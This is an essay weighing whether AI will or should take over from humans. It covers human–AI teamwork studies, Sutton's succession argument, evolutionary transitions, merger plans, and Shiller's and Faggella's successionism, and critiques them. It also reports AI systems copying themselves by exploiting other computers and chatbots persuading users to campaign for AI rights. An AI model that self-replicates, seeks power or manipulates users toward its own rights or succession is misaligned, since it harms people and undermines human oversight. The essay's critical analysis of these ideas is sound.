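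People may also need practice to recognise when a machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds that most of the experiments did little to help participants learn. Teams tended to do better when participants found out whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its answers, teams tended to do better if participants also got this feedback and worse if they did not. Without feedback, a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. The freestyle chess players got feedback after every game, which might help explain why amateurs worked so well with programs much stronger than themselves.

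Some teams do better than either the person or the machine would without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with the help of a conventional planning algorithm. In one version they used the algorithm's recommendation directly, and in another a language model revised it before the person made the final decision. The teams that included a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the person and the language model when each worked with only the algorithm. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but it shows that a person with the final say can improve on a current type of AI.

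### When people adopt wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how well people notice a chatbot's errors, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, about two-thirds of them with access to a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the others. Those with access could choose whether to consult it, and did so on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

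People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates it, because some participants would have given the same tempting answer anyway. But the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the chatbot also misled people who would otherwise have been right. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible if the machine is usually right. Here it was wrong about half the time, and participants had little way to know that.

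In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. The same participants received both rewards and feedback, so the experiment does not show which helped more.

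These rates suggest that, if participants found the right answer whenever they rejected a wrong one, those with rewards and feedback would improve on a machine that was right less than about 84% of the time (0.423 ÷ (0.423 + 0.078)) and worsen the results of a more accurate one. The threshold for the control group is about 62%. The real thresholds could be lower, because people who reject a wrong answer often give another wrong one. They could also be higher for experts working in their own field, or for people who override a machine less because they have learned that it is reliable.

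### Longer tasks

Research and software projects take days. The research organisation METR measures how far AI agents get on longer tasks by themselves. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

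A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of tasks of that length. In the earlier table, the person raises the score of a machine with 50% accuracy to 67.5%, a far larger gain than with more accurate machines. People may therefore add the most near the limit of what machines can do, and that limit keeps moving to longer tasks. The gain also depends on whether a person can check two days' work and find half the errors in less than two days. METR's measure covers agents working alone, so it does not show how much a human partner would add.

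Figures from OpenAI suggest that people still contribute to such tasks. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, as Licklider expected. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A trial without intervention would show how many of those tasks would have failed.

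Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made this estimate itself, using its own models as raters. The estimate indicates how quickly Anthropic is delegating work, but not whether the work gets better or worse as people do less of it.

Outside experts have judged a few complete projects by AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the companies that make these models have since released stronger ones. In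 these cases, though, the agents did the kind of work that took up most of Licklider's time but did not produce research that specialists would accept.

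## Machines as the next stage of increasing complexity

Some writers expect machines to take over eventually, however long people go on contributing to research. They regard machines as the latest stage in a growth of complexity that began with the Big Bang and produced stars, then life, then computers. Their case usually combines four claims: complexity has increased over cosmic history, machines continue the increase, machines will therefore inevitably take over from people, and this will be a good thing. Someone can accept the first two claims and still doubt the third, and whether a takeover would be good is a separate question.

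### Stages of the universe

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that human genes would soon lose an evolutionary race to machines. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things on Earth to reproduce were clay crystals. On this theory, the crystals came to use organic molecules, which later reproduced without the clay. Moravec thought something similar was about to happen to people. Genes had produced brains, brains had produced culture, and machines would soon carry that culture forward without genes or brains. He called these machines our "mind children" because they would inherit our knowledge instead of our DNA.

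Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take 10 trillion calculations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. A graphics card costing about $700 passed it in 2017, but nobody could make the card do what a brain does. Either speed was not enough or his estimate was too low. Restrepo cites estimates for the brain that are 1,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's.

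The inventor Ray Kurzweil divides all of history into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005): physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally a universe full of intelligence. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity", a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* calls his dates obsolete because scientists are still far from understanding the brain, let alone simulating it. That is a weak reason, since language models learned to write software without anyone simulating a brain.

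Kurzweil supports his forecast with a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between them get shorter. This pattern probably comes partly from how people choose milestones. Recent events are easy to date and seem important, so a historian in 1800 could have drawn a similar chart in which history sped up towards 1800.

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, gave a gentler version in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings that would think up to 10,000 times as fast as people and see us roughly as we see plants. He thought they would share the planet peacefully because overheating would endanger them too and living things keep the Earth cool. This repeats Butler's argument from dependence, but it gives the machines more reason to preserve forests and plankton than people, who are currently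 warming the planet.

Sutton sets out a four-stage version in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things. He sees the latest change as one from replication to design. Parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers who did know could change a mind however they liked, and the minds they designed could design others.

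By Sutton's own definition, today's language models are closer to replication than to design. Developers train them without understanding how the numbers inside them produce an answer, much as parents raise a child without understanding its brain. A trained model is also easier to copy than any organism. Sutton could answer that he means later systems, since he has a low opinion of language models. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he rates them as about a quarter of intelligence, and that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a mind that keeps learning from its own experience and runs on 20 watts.

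### Power per kilogram

Showing that complexity has increased, or that machines have more of it than people, requires a way to measure it. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) proposes "energy rate density", the energy that passes through a system per second for each gram of its mass. He bases the measure on energy because stars, trees and cities all need a flow of it to stay organised. Without that flow, a star would collapse and a tree would die. He divides by mass because total energy would rank any star above any animal.

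Chaisson gives his approximate figures in ergs per second per gram. The table divides them by 10,000 to convert them to watts per kilogram.

| System | Change over time | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | Dwarf galaxy to mature spiral | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| Sun | Young protostar to old red giant | 0.0001 to 0.012 |
| Plants | Early seed plants to the most efficient modern ones | 0.1 to 1 |
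| Animals | Fish and amphibians to mammals and birds | 0.3 to 10 |
| Human society | Early farmers to modern industrial society | 10 to 320 |
| Machines | Early industrial engines to jet aircraft | 10 to 3,200 |

The numbers rise in roughly the order in which these systems appeared, so something has increased over cosmic history, though it may not be complexity. The same calculation is easy to do for a brain, a rack of AI servers (Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 AI processors) and an electric kettle.

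| System | Power | Mass | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 1.4 kg | 14 |
| AI server rack | About 120,000 W | About 1,360 kg | 88 |
| Electric kettle | 2,000 W | 1 kg | 2,000 |

The rack scores about six times as high as the brain, which is consistent with the view that machines are the next stage. But the kettle scores 140 times as high as the brain and over 20 times as high as the rack. Filling it with a litre of water only halves its score.

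The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Science Musings (2000) pointed out that the Pentium microchip was then at the top of Chaisson's curve, at over 10 billion ergs per second per gram. That is over a million watts per kilogram, more than 10,000 times the AI rack's score, although the rack can do vastly more. The Pentium figure covers only the silicon, without its case, wiring or fan. Similarly, a 70 kg person using 100 watts scores only a tenth as much as the brain alone.

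Chaisson would probably reply that his measure applies to the energy organised systems use to stay organised, whereas a kettle just turns electricity into heat. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) writes that systems survive if they can use "optimum" amounts of energy, which need not be the largest. He could add that a kettle exists only as a product of industrial society, and that he claims only a general trend.

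This reply removes most of the measure's appeal. Chaisson wanted a number that anyone could calculate, but now someone must first decide which systems are organised and how much energy is optimal for each. He counts ordinary engines and jet aircraft, so he would need a reason to exclude the kettle other than already knowing that kettles are simple. His verbal definition of complexity is intricacy and variety among connected parts, and by that definition the brain is far more complex than the kettle.

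Some biologists have tried to measure complexity by counting genes. Chaisson objects that a person has about 22,300 genes, while a banana has about 37,000 and an apple about 57,000. But his own measure, energy rate density, ranks a kettle above a brain, so the same objection should rule it out, at least for comparing machines with people.

Chaisson's measure also gives lower scores to more efficient machines. If Sutton's company built a mind that ran on 20 watts and weighed as much as a human brain, it would score 14 watts per kilogram, far below today's server racks. The measure would count this as a loss of complexity, even though it would be a great engineering success.

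The claim that complexity has increased does not depend on his number. The early universe contained nothing as intricate as a cell, and no cell is as intricate as a brain. Machines have clearly become more intricate too, but they have not overtaken the people who make them on any agreed measure.

### A rising maximum without a drive

Complexity can increase without anything pushing it upwards. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began nearly as simple as it could be. Descendants could hardly become simpler, so as they varied, some became more complex. The most complex organisms therefore became more complex over time, even though most organisms remained bacteria.

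Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at level 0 and each moves up or down one level at every step with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 can only go up. After 100 steps, the average level is about 8 and the highest is typically about 34. After 400 steps, the average is about 16 and the highest is typically about 68. A historian who followed only the highest lineage would see steady progress, but most lineages would still be much closer to level 0.

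Another palaeontologist, Daniel McShea, worked out how to distinguish such a "passive" trend from a "driven" one, in which increases are more likely than decreases throughout. In a driven trend, the simplest forms usually become more complex too. Bacteria have stayed simple for more than three billion years, which suggests a passive trend, though it doesn't rule out a drive in some branches. McShea ran a more direct test by comparing the spines of ancestral mammals with those of their descendants. He measured complexity by how much the vertebrae in one spine differed from each other, and found no general tendency for it to increase.

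McShea later qualified this picture in *Biology's First Law* (2010), where he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that the parts of organisms tend to become more different from each other if nothing prevents it, because each part accumulates its own accidental changes. This is a tendency towards complexity, but natural selection can cancel or reverse it, and it has nothing to do with intelligence.

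Computing is different because its growth is a trend driven by people. Engineers deliberately try to make computers more capable, and companies pay them to do it. The growth will continue for as long as people want it to and can afford it, unless machines begin to drive it themselves. Forecasts of this growth therefore depend on investment, research and politics, and fourteen billion years of cosmic history add almost nothing to them.

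### Whether a takeover is inevitable

The sequence of stages gives no reason to expect each stage to replace the one before. Planets did not replace stars, and plants still need the Sun. If machines follow the same pattern, they will add to the living world and depend on it. Even if machines are the next stage, the claim that they will replace us needs a separate argument about competition or control.

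Chaisson writes that it seems "inevitable, indeed quite ordinary" that something will overtake humanity as the most complex system known. But the most complex system would not necessarily be in charge. He also allows that people might merge with machines, give way to them or coexist with them, so the trend he describes is compatible with very different futures. He calls the path of evolution unpredictable and says he is sceptical of forecasting, which seems inconsistent with calling evolution's next result inevitable.

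Sutton bases his conclusion that succession is inevitable on four claims, none of which is about cosmic history: nobody can impose a single view of how the world should go, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will continue past the human level to superintelligence, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton considers all four "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepts them too. If each claim had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66% (0.9⁴).

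Sutton predicts that power will pass either to AI or to humans augmented by AI. His prediction would therefore come true if people with powerful AI tools or implants held power, even though many people would call that human rule.

The step about world opinion matters most in practice, because it rules out an agreement not to build superintelligence. Governments have restrained technologies without agreeing on much else, even though none of them speaks for humanity. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. Countries phased out nearly all production of ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and no one is known to have cloned a person since.

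Attempts at restraint have also failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. AI is probably harder to restrain than any of these technologies, because it is profitable and militarily useful, and software is easy to hide. Training the largest models does take thousands of advanced chips, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest features, so governments could start by controlling the chip supply. But as training methods improve, developers will need fewer chips for the same result, so more and more parties would have to keep to the agreement.

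Coordination could therefore slow development without preventing it forever. If an agreement had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 200, and Sutton's argument requires only one collapse. But even if advanced machines are inevitable within a thousand years, people may be able to delay them beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive, and could use the extra time to make the machines safer or reach a more durable agreement.

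Sutton's expectation that researchers will work out how intelligence works is easier to accept. Human brains prove that matter can be intelligent, and developers have made a lot of progress with language models without understanding what they have built. It is unclear how long the rest will take, but Sutton's estimate that language models are a quarter of intelligence suggests that a lot of work remains.

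There is also no obvious reason why intelligence should stop at the human level. The size of a baby's head at birth and the supply of food limited human brains, but neither limits a data centre. Chess programs surpassed the world champion and kept improving. But Sutton claims that people will not stop, which is a claim about their choices. It depends largely on his claim that they cannot coordinate, so it adds little independent support.

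The last step, from intelligence to power, is weaker than the comparison between humans and gorillas suggests. Among humans, the most intelligent people seldom rule. Sutton says in the interview that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and lack of intelligence is hardly the reason. Power also depends on numbers, ownership, law and the desire for power. Manipulating others doesn't require a superior mind either. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* cites the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

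A superintelligent system with no lasting aims of its own would mostly make its owners more powerful. Sutton therefore needs something like Omohundro's argument that advanced systems will pursue resources whatever their goals. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* calls his claim that language models have no goals absurd. The last step of his argument does not cover the kind of AI that companies mostly build now if he is right about language models, and it applies sooner than he thinks if he is wrong.

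Sutton also encourages people to feel positive about succession, but nothing in his four-step argument supports that. Patel agreed with every step and still wanted people to influence what kind of succession happens.

### When separate organisms become one

Biologists have their own account of stages in the growth of complexity, and it allows for a future in which people neither stay in charge nor disappear. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced the growth of complexity in some lineages to a small number of events that changed how life stores and passes on information. In many of these events, organisms that had lived separately became parts of a larger one. The ancestors of our cells arose when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined together. Later, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in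 which most members never breed.

*A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes how, after such a transition, the parts can reproduce only as parts of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. A liver cell, for example, has no evolutionary future apart from the body's.

According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry held that the major evolutionary transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. The overview also mentions an alternative view, that each particular transition is a matter of chance but any evolution that continues to produce novelty will have some transitions. Even on that view, the next transition need not involve machines.

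In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey distinguishes two meanings of "major transition". One is a new way of storing and passing on information, as when people began to use language. The other is the formation of a new individual out of existing ones. Machines could bring about the first kind of transition while people remained separate from them or died out, but only the second would turn people and machines into a joint unit.

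Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine an AI system spread throughout society that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. The system would not reproduce, but economic and other competition would favour systems that coordinated people well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which people provide reproduction and energy and AI handles information. It lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

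These signs show influence, but they don't show that people and AI form one organism. Clocks and writing also changed how people live and what they remember, without becoming part of the same organism as their users. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives a stricter test. Combinations of people and AI would have to meet the conditions for natural selection, so a combination would have to reproduce as a whole and pass on its traits. He considers three ways this might come about.

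| How people and AI become linked | Whether the result would be a joint unit |
|---|---|
| AI becomes lasting infrastructure that affects who has children but does not reproduce | Not by itself, because the combination has no offspring |
| AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, and form partnerships with people | Yes, if lasting partnerships reproduce and pass on their traits |
| Children reliably inherit AI systems derived from their parents' | Yes, if the inherited combinations differ in success; Rainey considers this the clearest case |

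To illustrate inheritance, Rainey imagines that society gives each child an AI system derived from the ones the parents used. If some families' systems gave advice that led to more surviving grandchildren, and each grandchild received a version of the same system, selection would act on the family and its AI together. Parents already pass on phones, accounts and settings, but a teenager can quickly replace them. Human generations also last 25 years or more, so such selection would take centuries to change much.

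Businesses could change faster. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. They could if a company stored its routines, knowledge and methods of training and decision-making in an AI system. Somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and run a business much like the original. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most successful copies, and people would keep their jobs as long as they complied with the system. A fast-food chain already does something similar with manuals, so this seems more plausible in the near future than AI that families inherit. But employees would not yet be parts of an organism while they could still resign and work elsewhere.

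### What the human parts could lose

According to Rainey, the parts lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy, lost most of its genes. Its partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left and cannot live on their own. Rainey warns that the lineage that begins a transition need not end up in control, so people could create AI and then become dependent parts of a system it controls, as mitochondria did in the cell.

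For people, the equivalent losses would include the freedom to decide whether and with whom to have children, what work to do and whether to leave. These freedoms also suggest a way to tell how far a transition has gone. People are users or partners if they could reject AI and still earn a living and raise a family, but they are close to being parts if they can do so only with an AI system's participation.

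Hochberg is calmer, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He notes that the parts lost autonomy in earlier transitions, but that these transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is reassuring about the whole, but not about the parts. A body is stable partly because its cells die when it no longer needs them, and a person, unlike a cell, would have a view about dying for that reason.

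People could become part of a larger evolutionary unit without becoming part of a larger mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a combination of people and AI would need to be a single thinking individual as well as an evolutionary one. Ants in a colony form one unit of selection, but each ant has its own brain. People could likewise keep their own thoughts while losing control of how they live.

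Szathmáry now warns of something closer to replacement. In April 2026 he, the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, says that such AI could shift the units and substrates of evolution and begin a possible "Life 2.0". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research quotes Szathmáry as saying that it could "replace or at least dominate humans". This would be a major transition in the sense of a new way to store and pass on information, but humans would not be part of it.

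The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a published comment on the paper, thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close this danger is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They admit that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, which such evolution would require, but they do not show many generations of copies that differ and compete outside human control.

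Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it is not evidence of how likely the harm is. Their main proposal is that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would require worldwide coordination, which Sutton considers impossible. If governments could achieve it, they could also prevent the succession he calls inevitable.

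### Merging by choice

Some people hope to merge with machines so that machines do not replace them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge* that this merger had already begun, because phones and social media guide what people do and feel. He reasoned that humans and machines would conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, and that a merger was probably the best outcome. He thus starts from the rivalry account and recommends partnership as a way to avoid the conflict.

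Altman's idea of a merger ranges from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. A person can stop talking to a chatbot, but removing an implant may require surgery. A friendship leaves two parties with separate interests, so it does not remove the conflict Altman wants to avoid. The user also has no say in how the company that runs the chatbot changes it.

So far, brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In a study by Card and colleagues (2024), a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech very hard to understand tried to speak while 256 electrodes recorded activity in his brain. A computer turned the signals into text with 97.5% of the words correct, from a 125,000-word vocabulary. He could converse at about 32 words per minute, whereas people usually speak at around 150. The company Neuralink gave its first patient an implant in January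 2024 and had reported 21 trial participants by early 2026. Altman has co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026 and hopes to connect brains to computers without inserting electrodes into brain tissue.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of Neuralink, has argued that people need faster connections to computers to keep up with AI, because typing and speaking are slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but type, speak and play games at only about 10 bits per second. If the brain causes this limit, as they think, a faster connection will not remove it, although an implant could still help a paralysed person reach normal speed.

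Moravec's solution was to replace the brain altogether. He imagined a robot surgeon that swapped a patient's brain for software a little at a time while the patient stayed awake. Scientists are nowhere near being able to do this. In 2024 they completed a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of connections leaves out much of the information needed to make a working copy.

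Even a successful merger of people and machines might not keep people in control. Suppose a person's brain and a linked machine contribute equally at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After ten years, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total. The person could still be in charge if the machine continued to act on the brain's goals, but getting it to do so reliably is the same problem people already have with separate machines. People could also remain indispensable without being in control, just as mitochondria are essential to most complex cells but do not control them.

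## Whether replacement by machines could be good

Successionists argue that people should welcome a takeover by machines, which is a separate claim from the prediction that it will happen. In their view, lives are valuable because of traits such as consciousness, happiness, knowledge and love, whichever species has them. Machines could one day have more of these traits than people do, so a future of machines could be better than a human one.

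Many people already accept the first premise, since they would think it as wrong to torture a friendly, intelligent alien as to torture a person. The second is unproven, but nobody has shown that it is false. Even if both are true, they do not justify replacing anyone. If a machine would have a good life, that is a reason to create the machine, and people could do so and go on living themselves. A successionist needs two more premises: that the world has too little room for both, and that people could make room in an acceptable way. (Handover, the plan to give AI systems authority because people would benefit, is a different view and needs neither premise.)

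### Shiller's argument for dying out

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, assumes that people will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. It also assumes that designers could leave out many human flaws. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone's life go well, so people age, hurt each other and want things they cannot have.

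To these assumptions he adds a principle: if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small sacrifice to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are. The last clause matters because large choices affect who is born. A climate policy changes where people live and work, and so whom they have children with. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy. A woman born into a ruined climate therefore cannot complain that a better policy would have improved her life, because she would not have been born under that policy.

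Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate. Shiller reasons that the wrong must lie in choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, since no particular person would be worse off than she would otherwise have been. If so, it also seems wrong to pass up a much better-off population when choosing it would require little sacrifice.

The final step in the argument is that the land, energy and effort that support human lives could support better artificial ones. Shiller concludes that once this is possible, people should let humanity die out. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. He imagines people choosing artificial children instead, or each generation being much smaller than the one before, with the last humans enjoying the company of their artificial successors. He leaves open whether humanity has a duty to do this or whether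 it would merely be "the good and decent thing".

One objection to the case for replacement is that people owe future generations decent lives but not the best possible ones. On this view, ruining the climate is wrong because it leaves people with bad lives, but having healthy, happy human descendants is not wrong, even if machines would have been happier. Shiller anticipates this objection and replies that benefits must count for something, because nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, and people could hardly act if only the harms counted. That seems right, but benefits could count for something and still not justify extinction.

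The argument from resources is weaker than it looks. Suppose each unit of resources produces a well-being of 1 when it supports people and 5 when it supports machines. If machines get all 100 units, total well-being is 500. If people keep one unit, the total is 495 + 1 = 496, which is only 0.8% less. Someone who wants the highest possible total would still give machines the last unit, but Shiller's principle concerns great improvements, and it is doubtful that 0.8% is one. In the long run, machines might not need the Earth at all. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches it, so machines that could live in space could leave the planet to people and give up almost nothing. The conflict over resources is therefore serious only while people and machines both have to live on Earth.

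Voluntary extinction would also be hard to achieve. If couples had roughly one child each, every generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would fall to fewer than one after 33 generations, or about 1,000 years. South Koreans already have fewer children than that. But a small group with large families could reverse the decline. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America have been doubling in number about every 20 years, and at that rate they would reach eight billion in under 300 years. Extinction would therefore require either the consent of every community for centuries or force, which Shiller rejects. Without either, a smaller human population would live alongside machines.

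In a footnote, he extends his reasoning to animals, calling it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, ending the suffering of wild animals and making room for artificial creatures. Some readers will take this as a sign that the principle is flawed.

### Descendants, children and worthy successors

Moravec called machines our "mind children". The economist Robin Hanson gives the idea an evolutionary basis in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026). He observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even different ones. He counts future AIs as our descendants.

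Hanson means the word literally when he calls AIs descendants of humans. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, as he describes it, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist later, which tend to produce more of the same. A novelist's descendants include her novel and the authors who imitate it. If someone kicks a pebble into other pebbles, those count as descendants too, though the line soon ends. Hanson considers AIs especially worthy of indulgence because they have inherited so much human culture.

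One of Hanson's readers objected that stretching the word "descendant" to cover AIs does not show why anyone should care about them. People have learned from biology and tradition to love their children, not everything that carries their influence. Hanson himself thinks people should favour descendants that do little harm to their other descendants, which counts against any AI that would displace human children. Even a child born this year will have to share the job market and the power grid with future AIs.

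Sutton also compares AIs to children. In a passage quoted by Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he says that machines may "displace us from existence" but that we should not resist. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children instead of treating them as "machines that must be controlled". But parents do control small children, relaxing that control as the children become trustworthy, and children can usually flourish while their parents are still alive.

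If a machine had a mind like ours, keeping it under permanent control could amount to slavery. That would be a reason to give such machines rights, or not to build them, but not a reason for humanity to disappear. Ending human slavery did not require the rest of society to make way for the people who were freed.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher thinks artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. People could have that benefit while still having human grandchildren.

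Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses "worthy successor" to mean an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He says it would have to be conscious and have "autopoiesis", his term for the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI could simply be a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

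According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Samuel's newsletter version of the story, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy attended. Samuel takes this as a sign that successionism is becoming highly influential. This is weak evidence, because Carson attended too, and she had agreed to quote only the keynote speakers by name.

Faggella told an audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether we should let AI carry it if AI could spread it further. But one torch can light another and keep burning, so the comparison supports creating conscious machines, if that is possible, and gives no reason for humanity to end.

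### The claims of people already alive

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a more advanced alien civilisation sending a fleet to kill everyone on Earth and take its resources. He expects even admirers of digital minds would fight back, although the aliens are presumably conscious and have hopes of their own. He argues that the rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of merit, and that aliens willing to exterminate us would not be as superior as they thought.

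Shiller can agree, because he rules out force. But besides a natural death, many people want grandchildren, and want their language, religion or country to outlive them. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways of replacing them are force and trickery. Trickery is a realistic concern, because some chatbots have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights. A vote for human extinction would mean little if the machines proposed as successors had written the most persuasive arguments for it.

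A successionist may answer that the wishes of eight billion people matter less than the happiness of trillions of future machines. Whether this answer works depends on a long-running dispute in ethics. On the total view, adding a happy life improves the world much as making an existing life happier does. On the person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On this view, never creating the machines deprives no one, whereas ending humanity would frustrate the wishes of people who already exist.

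Shiller's argument fails on the person-affecting view, but that view makes it hard to explain why it is wrong to ruin the climate for people who would otherwise never exist. The total view makes this easy to explain, but it can imply that existing people should make almost unlimited sacrifices for beings who might never exist. Many philosophers look for a view in between, but none has won general agreement. A case for human extinction that depends on the total view is therefore uncertain.

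### Loyalty to one's own kind

Alexander recounts a well-known argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The usual word is "speciesist", modelled on "racist", for someone who favours a group because of a trait with no moral importance.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this preference in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. Successionists often ask what would be best for the universe, but Williams thought that the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. People value human life from within it, and in his view they need no outside justification for doing so. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve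 unless they remove us. If some humans were persuaded and took the aliens' side, Williams thought, "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left to ask.

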